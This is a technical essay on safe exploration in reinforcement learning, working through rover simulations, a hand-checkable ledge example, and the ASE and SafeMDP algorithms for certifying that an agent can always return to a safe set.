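At each repetition, the algorithm also makes the agent's current state the new home. With δ = 1 this does no harm, because the agent can go back through its earlier positions one by one to the start. With a lower δ, the risks can add up. If the agent took the full risk allowed at δ = 0.98 in each of fifty successive steps, its chance of being able to retrace them all could fall to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. This is pessimistic, because many steps carry no risk and the penalty exaggerates the risk of the rest. Still, the safety level applies to each plan separately, so it does not guarantee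 that the agent survives the whole run.

### The prior knowledge that does the work

The agent still could not explore if its beliefs about different state-action pairs were independent, because it would learn about the way back only by taking it, and v would stay as low as it was at the start. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow beliefs to be correlated across states, so that an observation in one state changes the estimated transition probabilities in another.

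In their grid world, every square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can go down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. On entering a square, it sees the heights of all the squares around it. The heights are independent, so the agent cannot infer one from another, but the transitions are correlated because a square's height affects every move into and out of it. Once the agent has seen the heights of two neighbouring squares, it knows whether it can move between them in each direction, even if it has not entered the second one.

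In one of their grids, a step to the south-east counts as unsafe at first because the agent knows of no return path. The agent then explores elsewhere, sees more of the map, and finds that a path exists, so its belief changes although the terrain does not.

This requires a lot of prior knowledge. The agent must know the rule that connects heights with possible moves, and it must be able to observe heights from a distance. When Roderick and colleagues compare the method with ASE, they single out the assumption that the agent starts with a function that computes transition probabilities from observable attributes of the states. The agent then has to learn only the attributes.

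### Exploring Mars in simulation

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. They divided the terrain into 5,000 20-metre squares and let the rover drive only on slopes between 45 degrees down and 5 degrees up. It could therefore descend up to 20 metres from one square to the next but climb only about 1.75 metres, so many descents had no direct way back.

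The rover began with a height map from satellite measurements, with an estimated error of about 25 centimetres. Its own instruments had an error of about 2 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres, so it could assess a slope before driving onto it. The measure of success was how much the rover reduced the entropy, or uncertainty, of its height map.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step, in seconds |
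|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

Even the most cautious of these rovers learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained one, which soon got stuck in a crater and had little left to observe for the rest of its 15,000 steps. The unconstrained rover's exploration method sends it wherever it expects to learn most and assumes it can always leave. The safe explorer gave up some promising destinations but remained able to move. A fifth rover, which applied the constraint to the average environment without the penalty, did as badly as the unconstrained one even at a level of 0.98.

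The results come from a single stretch of terrain, but Moldovan and Abbeel found the same effect in randomly generated grid worlds. The safety constraint increased the share of the map that the agent uncovered there, in tests of 20 to 1,000 trials per grid size.

The rover could not explore at a safety level of 1 because its belief about each height was a normal distribution, which never completely rules out any height. It could therefore never be sure that an uncertain slope offered a way back. Lowering the safety level, δ, from 0.98 to 0.70 increased the reduction in entropy almost fivefold, but the figures do not show how often a rover exploring at 0.70 would be lost.

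Adding the safety constraint also increases the planning time for the whole run from less than 7 hours to about 24, or 5.86 seconds per step. A few seconds of planning per square is acceptable for a rover that covers 20 metres in the time a signal from Earth takes to arrive, roughly a quarter of an hour. Turchetta and colleagues still consider the method computationally demanding even for small state spaces, because the agent has to solve a large linear program at every step.

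## How the proof of safety becomes circular

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover can judge a slope before driving onto it. ASE's agent learns where actions lead by taking them, and it may take only those in its current safe set.

Roderick and colleagues describe the resulting circularity in an appendix. To show that an edge pair is safe, the agent has to find a return policy for it. The agent can learn about that policy by sampling pairs in the safe set that resemble those on the way back, but it doesn't know which pairs are on the way back until it has found the policy. They write that the challenge is "to resolve this circularity" without exploring the whole safe set.

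They use the word only for this problem of choosing samples, the search problem. Two other dependences also obstruct the proof. In mutual dependence, each of two pairs is safe only if the other is. In the evidence problem, learning about the way back seems to require visiting pairs that the agent has not yet shown to be safe. ASE has to deal with all three, but the paper does not divide or name them this way. Separating them is useful because they differ in how serious they are and in what removes them.

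### A ledge next to a practice yard

The following invented environment is small enough to check by hand. An agent starts at home, H. A practice yard on one side has three positions, Q0, Q1 and Q2. A door on the other side leads to a ledge with two positions, L1 next to the door and L2 further along. A pit, D, is below the ledge. In each state the agent can take only the actions listed.

| State-action pair | Next state | Reward | In Z0? |
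|---|---|---|---|
| (H, walk) | Q0 | 0 | yes |
| (Q0, walk) | H | 0 | yes |
| (Q0, out) | Q1 | 0 | yes |
| (Q1, back) | Q0 with probability 0.8, Q2 with 0.2 | 0 | yes |
| (Q2, back) | Q1 | 0 | yes |
| (H, out) | L1 | 0 | no |
| (L1, back) | H with probability 0.8, L2 with 0.2 | 0 | no |
| (L2, back) | L1 | positive | no |
| (L1, jump) and (L2, jump) | D | 0 | no |
| any action in D | D | negative | no |

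An agent on L1 that tries to go back reaches home four times in five and otherwise slips along the ledge to L2. Movement in the yard works the same way, except that the agent cannot fall.

The first five pairs form the initial safe set, Z0. They all keep the agent in H and the yard, none has a negative reward, and the agent can get from any of these four states to any other. The only edge pair is (H,out). The agent has a reason to try it, because the only positive reward in the environment is for (L2,back), and an agent that stays in Z0 earns nothing.

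The ledge is in fact safe for an agent that always chooses "back". Let p be the probability that such an agent, starting on L1, ever gets home. It gets home at once with probability 0.8. Otherwise it slips to L2, and its next step takes it back to L1, where its chances are the same as before. So p = 0.8 + 0.2p, which gives p = 1. If e is the average number of steps, then

e = 1 + 0.2(1 + e), which gives e = 1.5.

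No fixed number of steps is sure to be enough, but the agent is certain to return eventually, and it meets no danger on the way. The pairs (H,out), (L1,back) and (L2,back) are therefore returnable, and together with Z0 they make up Z_safe. Anyone who has the table can work this out, but the agent has only the rewards and Z0.

### Mutual dependence

Suppose for the moment that the agent does have the table. A natural way to extend the safe set is to certify one pair at a time, by the rule that a pair qualifies if its reward is not negative and every state it can lead to already has a certified action. Starting from Z0, this rule can never certify a dangerous pair. Applied to the ledge, it gives the following:

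- (H,out) leads to L1, where the agent has not certified any action.
- (L1,back) may lead to H, which is fine, but it may also lead to L2, where the agent has not certified any action.
- (L2,back) leads to L1, where the agent has not certified any action.
- Both jumps lead to D, where every action has a negative reward.

The rule therefore certifies nothing beyond Z0. The agent can certify each of (L1,back) and (L2,back) only after the other, and (H,out) only after (L1,back). More data would not help, because the agent in this version already knows every transition probability.

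The argument has two premises, and the deadlock disappears if either is false. One premise is that the way back contains a loop. If "back" always led from L1 to H, the agent could certify (L1,back), then (L2,back) and (H,out). Such loops arise when actions have random outcomes. When every action has a single outcome, a shortest path home never visits the same state twice, so the agent can certify the path by working backwards from the safe set.

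*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) defines return in this way for a rover that knows where every action leads but not which states are safe. The definition is recursive. It starts with the states from which the rover can return to the previous safe set in one step, then adds those from which it can reach these in one step, and so on, always through states that the rover has certified as safe. Each stage depends on the one before, so the definition is not circular. On the ledge, a recursion that required a guaranteed return within one step, then two, and so on would never reach L1, because no number of steps is guaranteed to be enough.

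The other premise is that the agent judges pairs one at a time. An agent that considers (H,out), (L1,back) and (L2,back) together finds that they lead only to H and the ledge, where one of these pairs or a pair in Z0 is always available. ASE checks whole sets of pairs for this reason.

Although L1 now counts as safe because L2 does, and L2 because L1 does, the circularity lies in one method of proof and not in the property of being safe. Whether a pair belongs to Z_safe depends on the probability of a safe return, which on the ledge is 1 whether or not anyone has proved it. Z_safe was never defined by the rule "a pair is safe exactly if its reward is not negative and every next state has a safe action". That rule alone does not determine which pairs are safe, because with Z0 given, it is satisfied if all three pairs are safe and also if none of them is.

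The larger of the two solutions is not always the right one, however. Two rooms of a locked flat that lead only to each other would support each other in the same way, although neither has a path back to Z0. The ledge differs because it also has such a path.

*Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth* (2013) proves that the two conditions together are enough. The largest set of states that satisfies both contains exactly the states from which the agent can reach the target with probability 1. The local condition is that random transitions never take the agent out of the set, and the global condition is that every state in the set has a path to the target inside it. In the proof, the agent always takes the first step of a shortest path to the target. If a random transition takes it off that path, it is still in the set and can try again. On the ledge, the path is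 L2, L1, H, and the worst random outcome puts the agent back on L2.

A self-referential definition can also be precise. *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defines the same set of states as one fixed point inside another. A fixed point of a rule is a set that the rule leaves unchanged. If enlarging a rule's input never removes anything from its output, the rule has a unique largest fixed point and a unique smallest one. In a finite environment, the largest can be found by starting with all states and removing some, and the smallest by starting with none and adding some. The outer fixed point here is the largest, so L1 and L2 stay in unless something rules them out. The inner one is the smallest, built up from the target, and it excludes the locked flat. Mutual dependence therefore doesn't make the definition viciously circular, and an agent that knows the supports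 of all the pairs can find the set by computation alone.

### The evidence problem

Without the table, the agent doesn't know the supports of the three pairs, which it needs for the computation. It could find out where (L1,back) leads by taking it many times, but it would first have to take (H,out) to reach L1. It may not take (H,out) until it has shown that L1 has a safe action, and showing this requires the samples it can collect only on L1. Checking pairs together doesn't help, because the agent cannot tell which sets are closed without knowing the supports.

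The premises here are that the agent can learn where a pair leads only by taking it, and that it must not take a pair before it knows where that may lead. If both are true, no agent can get onto the ledge safely. We can show this by comparing the ledge with a second environment that is identical except that when "back" from L1 fails, the agent falls into the pit instead of slipping to L2.

While the agent stays in Z0, its observations follow the same probabilities in both environments, so the probability q that it ever takes (H,out) is also the same in both. In the second environment, an agent on L1 falls with probability at least 0.2 whatever it does, so its chance of disaster is at least 0.2q. If the designer allows a total failure probability of δ in either environment, q can be at most 5δ. With δ = 0.01, the agent must stay in Z0 forever with probability at least 0.95, even when the ledge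 is harmless.

So this circle is vicious, and the agent needs some prior knowledge that rules out the second environment. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) reach a similar conclusion about deterministic environments in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. They call safe exploration with a completely unknown model "almost impossible", because the agent could then discover unsafe transitions only by trial and error.

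They describe the agent's knowledge with an uncertain model, which assigns to each state-action pair a set of states containing the true next state. A feasible zone, which resembles a safe set, is a set of pairs that keeps the agent within its constraints whichever of these states is the true one. An agent that knows nothing about the ledge would have to assign all seven states, including D, to each pair on it. Its largest feasible zone would then be Z0, and nothing it observed in Z0 would shrink the sets assigned to pairs on the ledge.

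Yang and colleagues prove that the largest feasible zone can grow only if data from inside it improve the model outside it, and that this requires some assumption of continuity. They say that nearly all earlier methods made such assumptions but gave only intuitive reasons for them. In an environment with seven separate states, nothing varies continuously, but if two state-action pairs are known to be similar, data about one can improve the model of the other. Moldovan and Abbeel had already called it critical for safety that an agent can learn about state-action pairs before visiting them.

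Once there is a link between the inside and outside of the zone, the dependence between the zone and the model can help the agent. A larger zone supplies more data, which reduce the model's uncertainty and so justify a still larger zone. The algorithm of Yang and colleagues alternates between updating the zone and updating the model until neither changes, which they call an equilibrium. Without a link, the ledge agent is at its equilibrium from the first step. Even with a link, Yang and colleagues show that finding the least uncertain model the data allow is equivalent to the clique decision problem, another NP-hard problem, so their practical algorithm only approximates it.

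The agent can prove an action safe without knowing exactly where it leads. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) defines safety by a recovery route to the initial safe set. The agent normally cannot calculate the set of all safe states because the transitions are unknown, so the paper uses a set that the agent can calculate. For each state-action pair, the agent lists the outcomes that are consistent with what it knows, and it may take the action if all of them lie in the safe set. On the ledge, it would be enough to know that (L2,back) leads to either L1 or H and where (L1,back) can lead, but the agent would still have to get this knowledge from somewhere.

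*DOPE* (2021), an algorithm for learning under safety constraints, assumes the agent starts with a baseline policy it knows to be safe. In the ledge example, Z0 gives the agent such a start, but the agent is still stuck because it can't infer anything about the ledge from knowing how to stay safe in the yard, unless the two are alike.

The evidence problem goes away if either premise is false. Dropping the second premise means letting the agent try a pair whose consequences it does not know, and the comparison of the two environments shows how little of this risk a strict safety requirement allows. Safe methods therefore drop the first premise and find a way to learn about a pair without trying it. Murali's rover infers the safety of a state from nearby measurements, and ASE's agent uses analogies, from which it would infer that (L1,back) behaves like (Q1,back).

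Such links do not let the agent explore everything that is safe. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) restricts the agent to policies that remain safe and end in the safe set under all dynamics the agent still considers possible. It points out that exploration cannot discover safe policies disconnected from these if finding them would mean running a policy that might be unsafe. A second safe ledge would stay unexplored for the same reason if the agent could reach it only by a leap with no counterpart in the yard.

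### The search problem

Now suppose the agent does have analogies between the yard and the ledge. It can safely sample (Q0,out), (Q1,back) and (Q2,back) and infer from them where (H,out), (L1,back) and (L2,back) lead, but it still has to decide what to sample.

This is the circle that Roderick and colleagues describe. The agent can tell from the analogies that Q2 resembles L2, but not that L2 matters, because it doesn't know that going back from L1 can lead to L2. It learns this by sampling (Q1,back), which it has no particular reason to do until it knows that (H,out) leads to L1.

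This hardly matters in the yard, where Z0 has only five pairs and the agent can sample them all. If it needed 500 samples of each pair, (Q2,back) would take the longest, because the agent reaches Q2 only by failing to get back from Q1. Each trip out from Q0 takes 2.5 steps and yields 0.25 samples of (Q2,back) on average, so collecting all the samples would take about 5,000 steps. But if Z0 also contained a warehouse with 1,000 pairs that resemble nothing on the ledge, sampling each of them 500 times would take at least another 500,000 steps without helping the agent learn about the way back.

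The argument thus assumes that it is impractical for the agent to sample everything. If the agent can do so, the circularity disappears. The search problem affects how long the proof takes, not whether the agent stays safe or whether a proof is possible. The guarantee for ASE reflects this, since its bound on the number of poor steps allows many visits to every state-action pair in the environment. Roderick and colleagues say that the bound does not capture the benefit of choosing samples well, which they demonstrate by experiment instead.

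An agent that already knows the transitions does not have this problem in the same form. Murali's rover can plan its way back from the known transitions, so it only has to find out which states are safe. It considers the certified states from which one step leads to a state that might be safe but is not yet certified, and goes to the one whose safety value is most uncertain. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) is closer to ASE because it directs its samples towards a particular target instead of certifying everything it can.

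To find relevant samples, the agent needs only a list of candidate pairs that includes the return path and is much shorter than the whole safe set, even if some of the pairs are useless. It does not need to know the return path first, as the argument also assumes it must. ASE builds such a list by a breadth-first search outwards from the edge pair.

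## Checking a whole set of actions together

The three pairs on the ledge, (H,out), (L1,back) and (L2,back), pass a test together that none of them passes alone. The agent therefore has to find out which pairs belong together, but it cannot try every combination, because 100 pairs form about 10³⁰ different sets. If two sets are closed, so is their union, since every possible next state keeps the action it already had. All the closed sets within a given list of pairs therefore combine into a single largest one, which the agent can look for directly.

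### Growing a set and pruning a set

To look for a fixed point of a rule, the agent can either start with pairs it has already certified and add more, or start with every pair that might qualify and remove those that don't. The two methods may produce different sets.

One rule is that every possible next state must have an action in the set. Growing from Z0 by this rule adds nothing on the ledge. An agent that knows all the transitions can instead prune by the same rule, starting with Z0 and the five other pairs whose reward is not negative. It removes both jumps because they lead to the pit, D, where every action has a negative reward, and then finds nothing else to remove.

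The agent removes a pair only when one of its possible next states has no action left in the set. For these three pairs, that cannot happen until one of them has already been removed, so pruning keeps all three.

The same is true of the two rooms in the locked flat, so the agent must also check that every pair has a path back to the safe set. To do this, it can start with the safe set, add the pairs that may lead into it, then add the pairs that may lead to those, and so on. *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2025) proves that, in systems where a state may have several successors, growing a set backwards from a target in this way finds exactly the states with a path to that target.

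When every action has only one possible result, growing is enough.

### SafeMDP: known moves on unknown ground

SafeMDP, the rover algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, works in such an environment. The algorithm is given the state f(s,a) that action a leads to from state s, but not the safety feature r(s), a number that must not fall below a threshold h. The rover can take noisy measurements of r(s) by visiting s.

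The rover can judge unvisited states because r is Lipschitz continuous with a known constant L. Writing d(s,s′) for the distance between two states, Turchetta and colleagues define the states that a rover could classify as safe if it knew r on a set S to within ε:

R_safe(S) = S ∪ { s : r(s′) − ε − L·d(s,s′) ≥ h for some s′ in S }.

With h = 0, ε = 0.2 and L = 0.5 per metre, a state where r is 1.2 certifies every state within two metres.

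The rover may be unable to get to a certified state, so a second operator collects the states it can reach in at most one step:

R_reach(S) = S ∪ { f(s′,a) : s′ in S, a available in s′ }.

A third deals with the way back. If X is the ground that the rover may cross and S is the set it has to return to, then

R_ret(X,S) = S ∪ { s in X : f(s,a) is in S for some action a }.

This adds the states from which the rover can return in one step. Applying the operator again, with the enlarged set as the target, adds those from which it needs two steps, and so on. The set stops growing after at most as many repetitions as there are states. The limit, R̄_ret(X,S), contains every state with a path to S through X.

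A state has to pass all three tests:

R_ε(S) = R_safe(S) ∩ R_reach(S) ∩ R̄_ret(R_safe(S), S).

The tests cover different distances. The rover goes only one step beyond S, but its path back may be long and may cross states it has never visited, provided that it can certify each of them from S. After the step, it can measure r in the new state and apply R_ε to the larger set. Repeating this from the initial safe set S0 leads to a limit, R̄_ε(S0), which is the largest set that one can hope to classify as safe at accuracy ε with any algorithm that never visits an unsafe state.

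### How the rover estimates safety and chooses measurements

The definition of R_safe uses the true values of r, which the rover has to estimate. The rover models r as a Gaussian process, which gives each state s an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s). The confidence interval for r(s) is μ(s) ± √β·σ(s), where β sets the degree of caution. The rover intersects each new interval with all earlier intervals for that state, so the lower bound l(s) never falls and a state classified as safe keeps that classification. It then certifies new states by the Lipschitz test, with l(s′) in place of r(s′) − ε.

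To enlarge the safe set, the rover measures at expanders. A safe state is an expander if the best plausible measurement there, equal to the upper end of its interval, would certify at least one uncertified state. Suppose the interval for r(s) is 0.2 to 1.5, with h = 0 and L = 0.5 as before. The lower end certifies states up to 0.4 metres away, while the upper end would certify states up to 3 metres away. If any state within those 3 metres is uncertified, s is an expander.

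The rover takes the shortest path through certified states to the expander with the widest interval and measures r there. It repeats this until no expander has an interval wider than ε.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters a state where r is below h, and that at some point its safe set contains all of R̄_ε(S0) and nothing outside R̄_0(S0), the limit for perfect accuracy. This happens after at most t measurements, where t is the smallest number for which

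t / (β_t·γ_t) ≥ C·|R̄_0(S0)| / ε².

C depends on the measurement noise, and γ_t is the most information that t measurements can provide about r. If r can change rapidly from one state to the next, γ_t is larger and the rover needs more measurements. The bound does not count the steps between measurements, which Turchetta and colleagues expect to far outnumber the measurements.

The proof of completeness relies on R_ε never returning a smaller set when given a larger one. Any set that contains S0 and that R_ε leaves unchanged must therefore contain the whole limit R̄_ε(S0). So if the current safe set is missing part of the limit, R_ε can add a state to it. Some state already in the safe set is close enough to certify the new one once the rover knows r at that safe state to within ε. Until then, that safe state is an expander. The rover keeps measuring at expanders until their intervals are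 narrow enough, and then the safe set grows. There are finitely many states to add, so the process ends.

### The rover experiment

In their Martian simulation, Turchetta and colleagues used squares one metre wide. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the safety limit at 25 degrees, which allows a rise of about 47 centimetres from one square to the next. Because safety depends on the direction of travel, they inserted an intermediate state for each action and attached the safety feature to it. They modelled the terrain heights with a Gaussian process, using a standard deviation of 10 metres, a length scale of 14.5 metres and measurement noise of 7.5 centimetres.

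SafeMDP reached its coverage of over 80 per cent within 525 iterations. A version that ignored expanders and always measured the most uncertain safe transition also stayed safe, but it covered only a small part of the safely reachable area in the same number of iterations. A rover with no safety limit crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted a slope that was too steep. A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe action.

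These results do not test the theorem directly. The theorem requires β to grow with the number of measurements and includes a term with a factor of 300, whereas the experiment fixed β at 2. The intervals therefore extended about 1.4 standard deviations on each side, which covers a normally distributed quantity about 84 per cent of the time. Turchetta and colleagues say they chose this value to aim for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration.

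Conference reviewers of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues asked how to choose these settings for terrain whose heights are unknown. One objected that the Lipschitz constant L is rarely known in practice, that a cautiously high value slows exploration, and that no finite value exists where safety changes abruptly, as at an obstacle. The experiment avoided part of this objection because it classified states by the Gaussian-process intervals alone and used L only to find expanders. A wrong L could therefore waste measurements but not make the rover unsafe. The rover's safety depended on whether the Gaussian process described the terrain well.

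### What changes when actions have random results

Another reviewer asked whether SafeMDP could do without deterministic transitions. The difficulty lies in R_ret, which accepts a state if some action leads to the target. "Leads to" becomes ambiguous when an action has several possible results, because it could mean that the action may lead to the target or that it must.

Neither reading works on its own. Under the "may" reading, R_ret accepts L1 because "back" may lead home, but it also accepts L1 in the version of the ledge where a failed "back" drops the agent into the pit. Under the "must" reading, R_ret rejects L1 in both versions.

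SafeMDP's rover avoids this difficulty because its transitions are known and deterministic. The remaining circularity is mainly the evidence problem, which the rover solves by inferring from nearby measurements whether the ground on the way back is safe. ASE must also learn where actions lead and allow for each action having several possible results. Its test for safe sets therefore grows sets under the "may" reading and prunes them under the "must" reading.

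### How ASE enlarges its safe set

Roderick and colleagues call this test Algorithm 2. ASE runs it whenever a new sample changes the confidence intervals. The input is the current safe set, Ẑ_safe, which starts as Z0.

The algorithm first lists as candidates the state-action pairs outside Ẑ_safe that have a non-negative reward and whose support the agent knows. The agent counts a support as known when the confidence interval for the pair's transition probabilities is narrower than τ/2, where τ is a known lower bound on every non-zero transition probability. A pair can meet this condition through analogies even if the agent has never tried it.

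Three loops then narrow the list down:

1. The reachable loop starts with the candidates whose state is in Ẑ_safe, which are edge pairs. It adds every candidate whose state is a possible next state of a pair already on the list, until there are no more to add.
2. The returnable loop starts with an empty list. It adds a reachable pair if at least one of its possible next states is in Ẑ_safe or has an action already on the new list.
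3. The closed loop starts with all the returnable pairs. It removes a pair if any of its possible next states is outside Ẑ_safe and has no action on the list, and continues until there is nothing to remove.

The algorithm repeats all three loops with the remaining pairs as the new candidates until a complete round removes none. It then adds those pairs to Ẑ_safe together.

### The algorithm on the ledge

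Suppose the agent knows the supports of (H,out), (L1,back) and (L2,back). All three have non-negative rewards, so they are the candidates. The reachable loop starts with (H,out), which leads to L1, so it adds (L1,back). That pair may lead to L2, so it adds (L2,back).

The returnable loop first adds (L1,back), the only candidate that can lead directly into the safe set. It then adds (H,out) and (L2,back), because both lead to L1, where "back" is now on the list. The closed loop removes nothing, because every possible next state is in the safe set or has an action on the list. All three pairs enter the safe set together, so the agent never has to certify one before another.

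Now suppose the agent does not know the support of (L2,back). The candidates are (H,out) and (L1,back), and both pass the reachable and returnable loops, because the agent may get home from L1. But (L1,back) may also lead to L2, which has no action on the list, so the closed loop removes (L1,back). L1 then has no action left, so (H,out) is removed too.

A third case adds an action "wait" at L2, which has zero reward and always keeps the agent there. The agent knows the support of (L2,wait) but still not that of (L2,back). The pairs (H,out), (L1,back) and (L2,wait), together with Z0, now form a closed set in which no pair has a negative reward. An algorithm that checked only closedness and rewards would accept them. An agent that slipped to L2 would then be unharmed but unable to leave, because waiting would be the only action it had certified there. ASE avoids this because its returnable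 loop excludes (L2,wait), which can never lead back, and its closed loop then removes the other two pairs.

| Supports the agent knows | After the reachable loop | After the returnable loop | After the closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| (H,out), (L1,back), (L2,back) | all three | all three | all three |
| (H,out), (L1,back) | both | both | none |
| (H,out), (L1,back), (L2,wait) | all three | (H,out), (L1,back) | none |

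In each of these cases the first round gives the final answer, but sometimes the algorithm needs to repeat the loops. Suppose that the agent knows the supports of all four pairs, but that "back" from L2 now has a small chance of ending in the pit. All four pairs pass the returnable loop in the first round, since (L2,back) may lead to L1 and waiting on L2 leaves the agent where "back" is available. The closed loop then removes (L2,back) because of the pit. It keeps the other three pairs because they are closed without (L2,back), even though the agent now has no way off L2. In the second round the returnable loop leaves out (L2,wait), and the closed loop removes the remaining two pairs.

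The algorithm adds pairs permanently but removes them provisionally. Each time it runs, it starts again with every candidate pair, so (L1,back) returns to the list and, if (L2,back) is harmless, passes once the agent has learned the support of (L2,back). When an agent knows all the supports, pruning can give a definite negative answer. *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* proves that from any state such a procedure rules out, the probability of never reaching the target has a positive lower bound, whatever strategy the agent follows.

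### Why the enlarged set is safe

Roderick and colleagues prove several properties of Algorithm 2, all assuming that the confidence intervals are correct. In Lemma 3, they prove by induction that the enlarged set is safe. Z0 is safe by assumption. For the inductive step, suppose that the set was safe before the latest run of the algorithm. Every new pair has a non-negative reward, because the algorithm considers no others. Every possible next state of a new pair has an action in the enlarged set, because otherwise the closed loop would have removed the pair. This last step requires the agent to know the support exactly, because the closed loop would not check a possible next state that the agent had overlooked.

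The enlarged set is also communicating (Lemma 4). No pair drops out in the final round, so all three loops end with the same list of pairs. The order in which the returnable loop added them gives the agent a way back. The loop added a pair only when at least one of its possible next states was already in the old safe set or already had an action on the list. If the agent always chooses the action that the loop added first for its current state, it has some chance of following this chain back to the old safe set, where it can move freely. The reachable loop supplies a similar chain from the old safe set to each new state.

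This only shows that the agent has some chance of getting from one state to another. A further lemma turns that chance into a certainty. Choose a destination, and let x be the probability of never reaching it from the worst starting state in the set. Because the set is finite, there are a number of steps, n, and a probability p > 0 such that the agent reaches the destination within n steps with probability at least p, wherever in the set it starts. To miss the destination forever, the agent has to miss it for n steps and then miss it forever from wherever it is by then. Since the set is closed, it is still in the set, so the probability of this second failure is at most x. Therefore

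x ≤ (1 − p)·x,

which is possible only if x = 0. On the ledge, an agent that keeps choosing "back" gets home within two steps with probability at least 0.8, whether it starts on L1 or on L2.

Since the enlarged set is safe and communicating and contains Z0, the agent can safely return to Z0 from every pair in it. Every pair ASE adds is therefore in Z_safe, although the algorithm never computes the probability of return.

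### A standard problem in verification

Researchers in formal verification, who prove mathematically that systems behave as intended, call the same kind of set an end-component. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) defines it as a set of states that random transitions cannot leave and in which every state has a path to every other. An end-component is maximal if it is not part of a larger one.

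*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) proves, for a model with uncertain transition probabilities, that two end-components that share a state always merge into a larger one. The same reasoning applies to ASE. If two extensions of Ẑ_safe are closed and communicating, so is their union, because the agent can travel from one to the other through Ẑ_safe. There is therefore one largest extension, and Algorithm 2 finds it. In verification terms, this extension is the maximal end-component that contains Z0 in an environment restricted to Z0 and the non-negative pairs whose supports the agent knows.

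The basic method in *Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives* (2018) finds all maximal end-components of an MDP by a similar alternation. It divides the states into parts in which every state can reach every other, then removes the states from which a random transition may leave their part. Removing states may cut some of the paths between those that remain, so the method divides them again. ASE repeats its loops for the same reason.

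Roderick and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that Algorithm 2 runs in polynomial time. Every round except the last removes at least one candidate, so there are at most about |S||A| rounds. Within a round, every pass of a loop except the last adds or removes at least one pair. With 100 pairs, this makes at most about 100 rounds of three loops, each with about 100 passes over 100 pairs, or three million checks. Most runs should need far fewer, as on the ledge, where one or two rounds are enough.

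### Why nothing provable is missed

An algorithm that always returned Z0 would also be safe, communicating and fast. Lemma 6 rules out such excessive caution. It concerns an edge pair from which some return policy leads back to Ẑ_safe with probability 1, together with all the pairs that the agent might visit on the way. If the agent knows the supports of all these pairs and none has a negative reward, Algorithm 2 adds them all. The lemma as printed omits the condition on rewards, but Roderick and colleagues include it in their proof outline, and the algorithm would reject the pairs if the condition did not hold.

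These pairs are all candidates at the start. The agent can reach each of them from the edge pair by a series of possible steps, so they all pass the reachable loop. Each also has a series of possible steps back to Ẑ_safe, since otherwise the return would not be certain, so they all pass the returnable loop. Suppose the closed loop removed some of them, and consider the first one removed. One of its possible next states would have to be outside Ẑ_safe and have no action on the list. But the return policy has an action for that state, and together they form one of the pairs on the way back, which must still be on the list. This is a contradiction, so the closed loop removes none of them, in this round or any later one.

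The lemma requires known supports along only one return policy. Suppose L1 also had a ladder, and the agent knew that it always led home but did not know the support of (L2,back). The closed loop would still remove (L1,back), because the agent might slip to L2. It would keep (H,out) and (L1,ladder), so the agent could step onto the ledge and climb down again. Without the ladder, the one unknown support at L2 is enough to keep the agent off the ledge.

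## Learning about an action without taking it

To get onto the ledge, the agent has to know the supports of (H,out), (L1,back) and (L2,back), but it isn't allowed to try any of these pairs first. It needs prior knowledge that connects them with pairs in the yard, which Roderick and colleagues supply as analogies.

### What an analogy consists of

Let (s,a) be the pair the agent wants to know about and (s̃,ã) a similar pair that it can safely try. A function α matches their outcomes. For each state s′ that might follow (s,a), it gives a counterpart s̃′ = α(s,a,s′,s̃,ã) that might follow (s̃,ã). A distance Δ then limits how far the probabilities of matched states can differ in total:

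Σ_{s′} | T(s,a,s′) − T(s̃,ã,s̃′) | ≤ Δ((s,a),(s̃,ã)).

The sum on the left, called the L1 distance, is 0 if all matched states have equal probabilities and 2 if the two pairs have no matched outcomes in common, so the agent learns nothing from Δ = 2.

In the ledge example, a natural matching swaps H with Q0, L1 with Q1 and L2 with Q2, and leaves D unchanged. Getting from L1 to H then corresponds to getting from Q1 to Q0, and slipping from L1 to L2 corresponds to slipping from Q1 to Q2. The probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 in both places, so the true distance is 0. Without the matching, the distance would be 2, because (L1,back) leads only to H or L2 and (Q1,back) leads only to Q0 or Q2. A designer who is unsure how alike the two places are can supply a larger Δ, such as 0.05, because Δ only has to be an upper bound.

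An analogy can rule out the second environment, in which a failed "back" from L1 drops the agent into the pit. In that environment, (L1,back) leads to L2 with probability 0 and to D with probability 0.2. In the yard, (Q1,back) leads to L2's counterpart, Q2, with probability 0.2 and to D with probability 0. These differences add up to 0.4, so any Δ below 0.4 between the two pairs is enough to rule the environment out.

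### From the yard to the ledge

The agent estimates a pair's transition probabilities by counting how often each next state occurs. After n visits, ASE's confidence interval for the estimate has the width

ε_T = √( 2·[ ln(2^|S| − 2) − ln δ_T ] / n ),

where δ_T is the permitted chance that this interval is wrong. As long as the interval is right, the L1 distance between the estimated and true probabilities is at most ε_T. The term 2^|S| − 2 is the number of ways to pick some of the states but not all of them, since the bound has to hold for every such group at once.

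To carry an estimate over to a similar pair, the agent relabels the next states with α and adds Δ to the width:

width at (s,a) = ε_T(s̃,ã) + Δ((s,a),(s̃,ã)).

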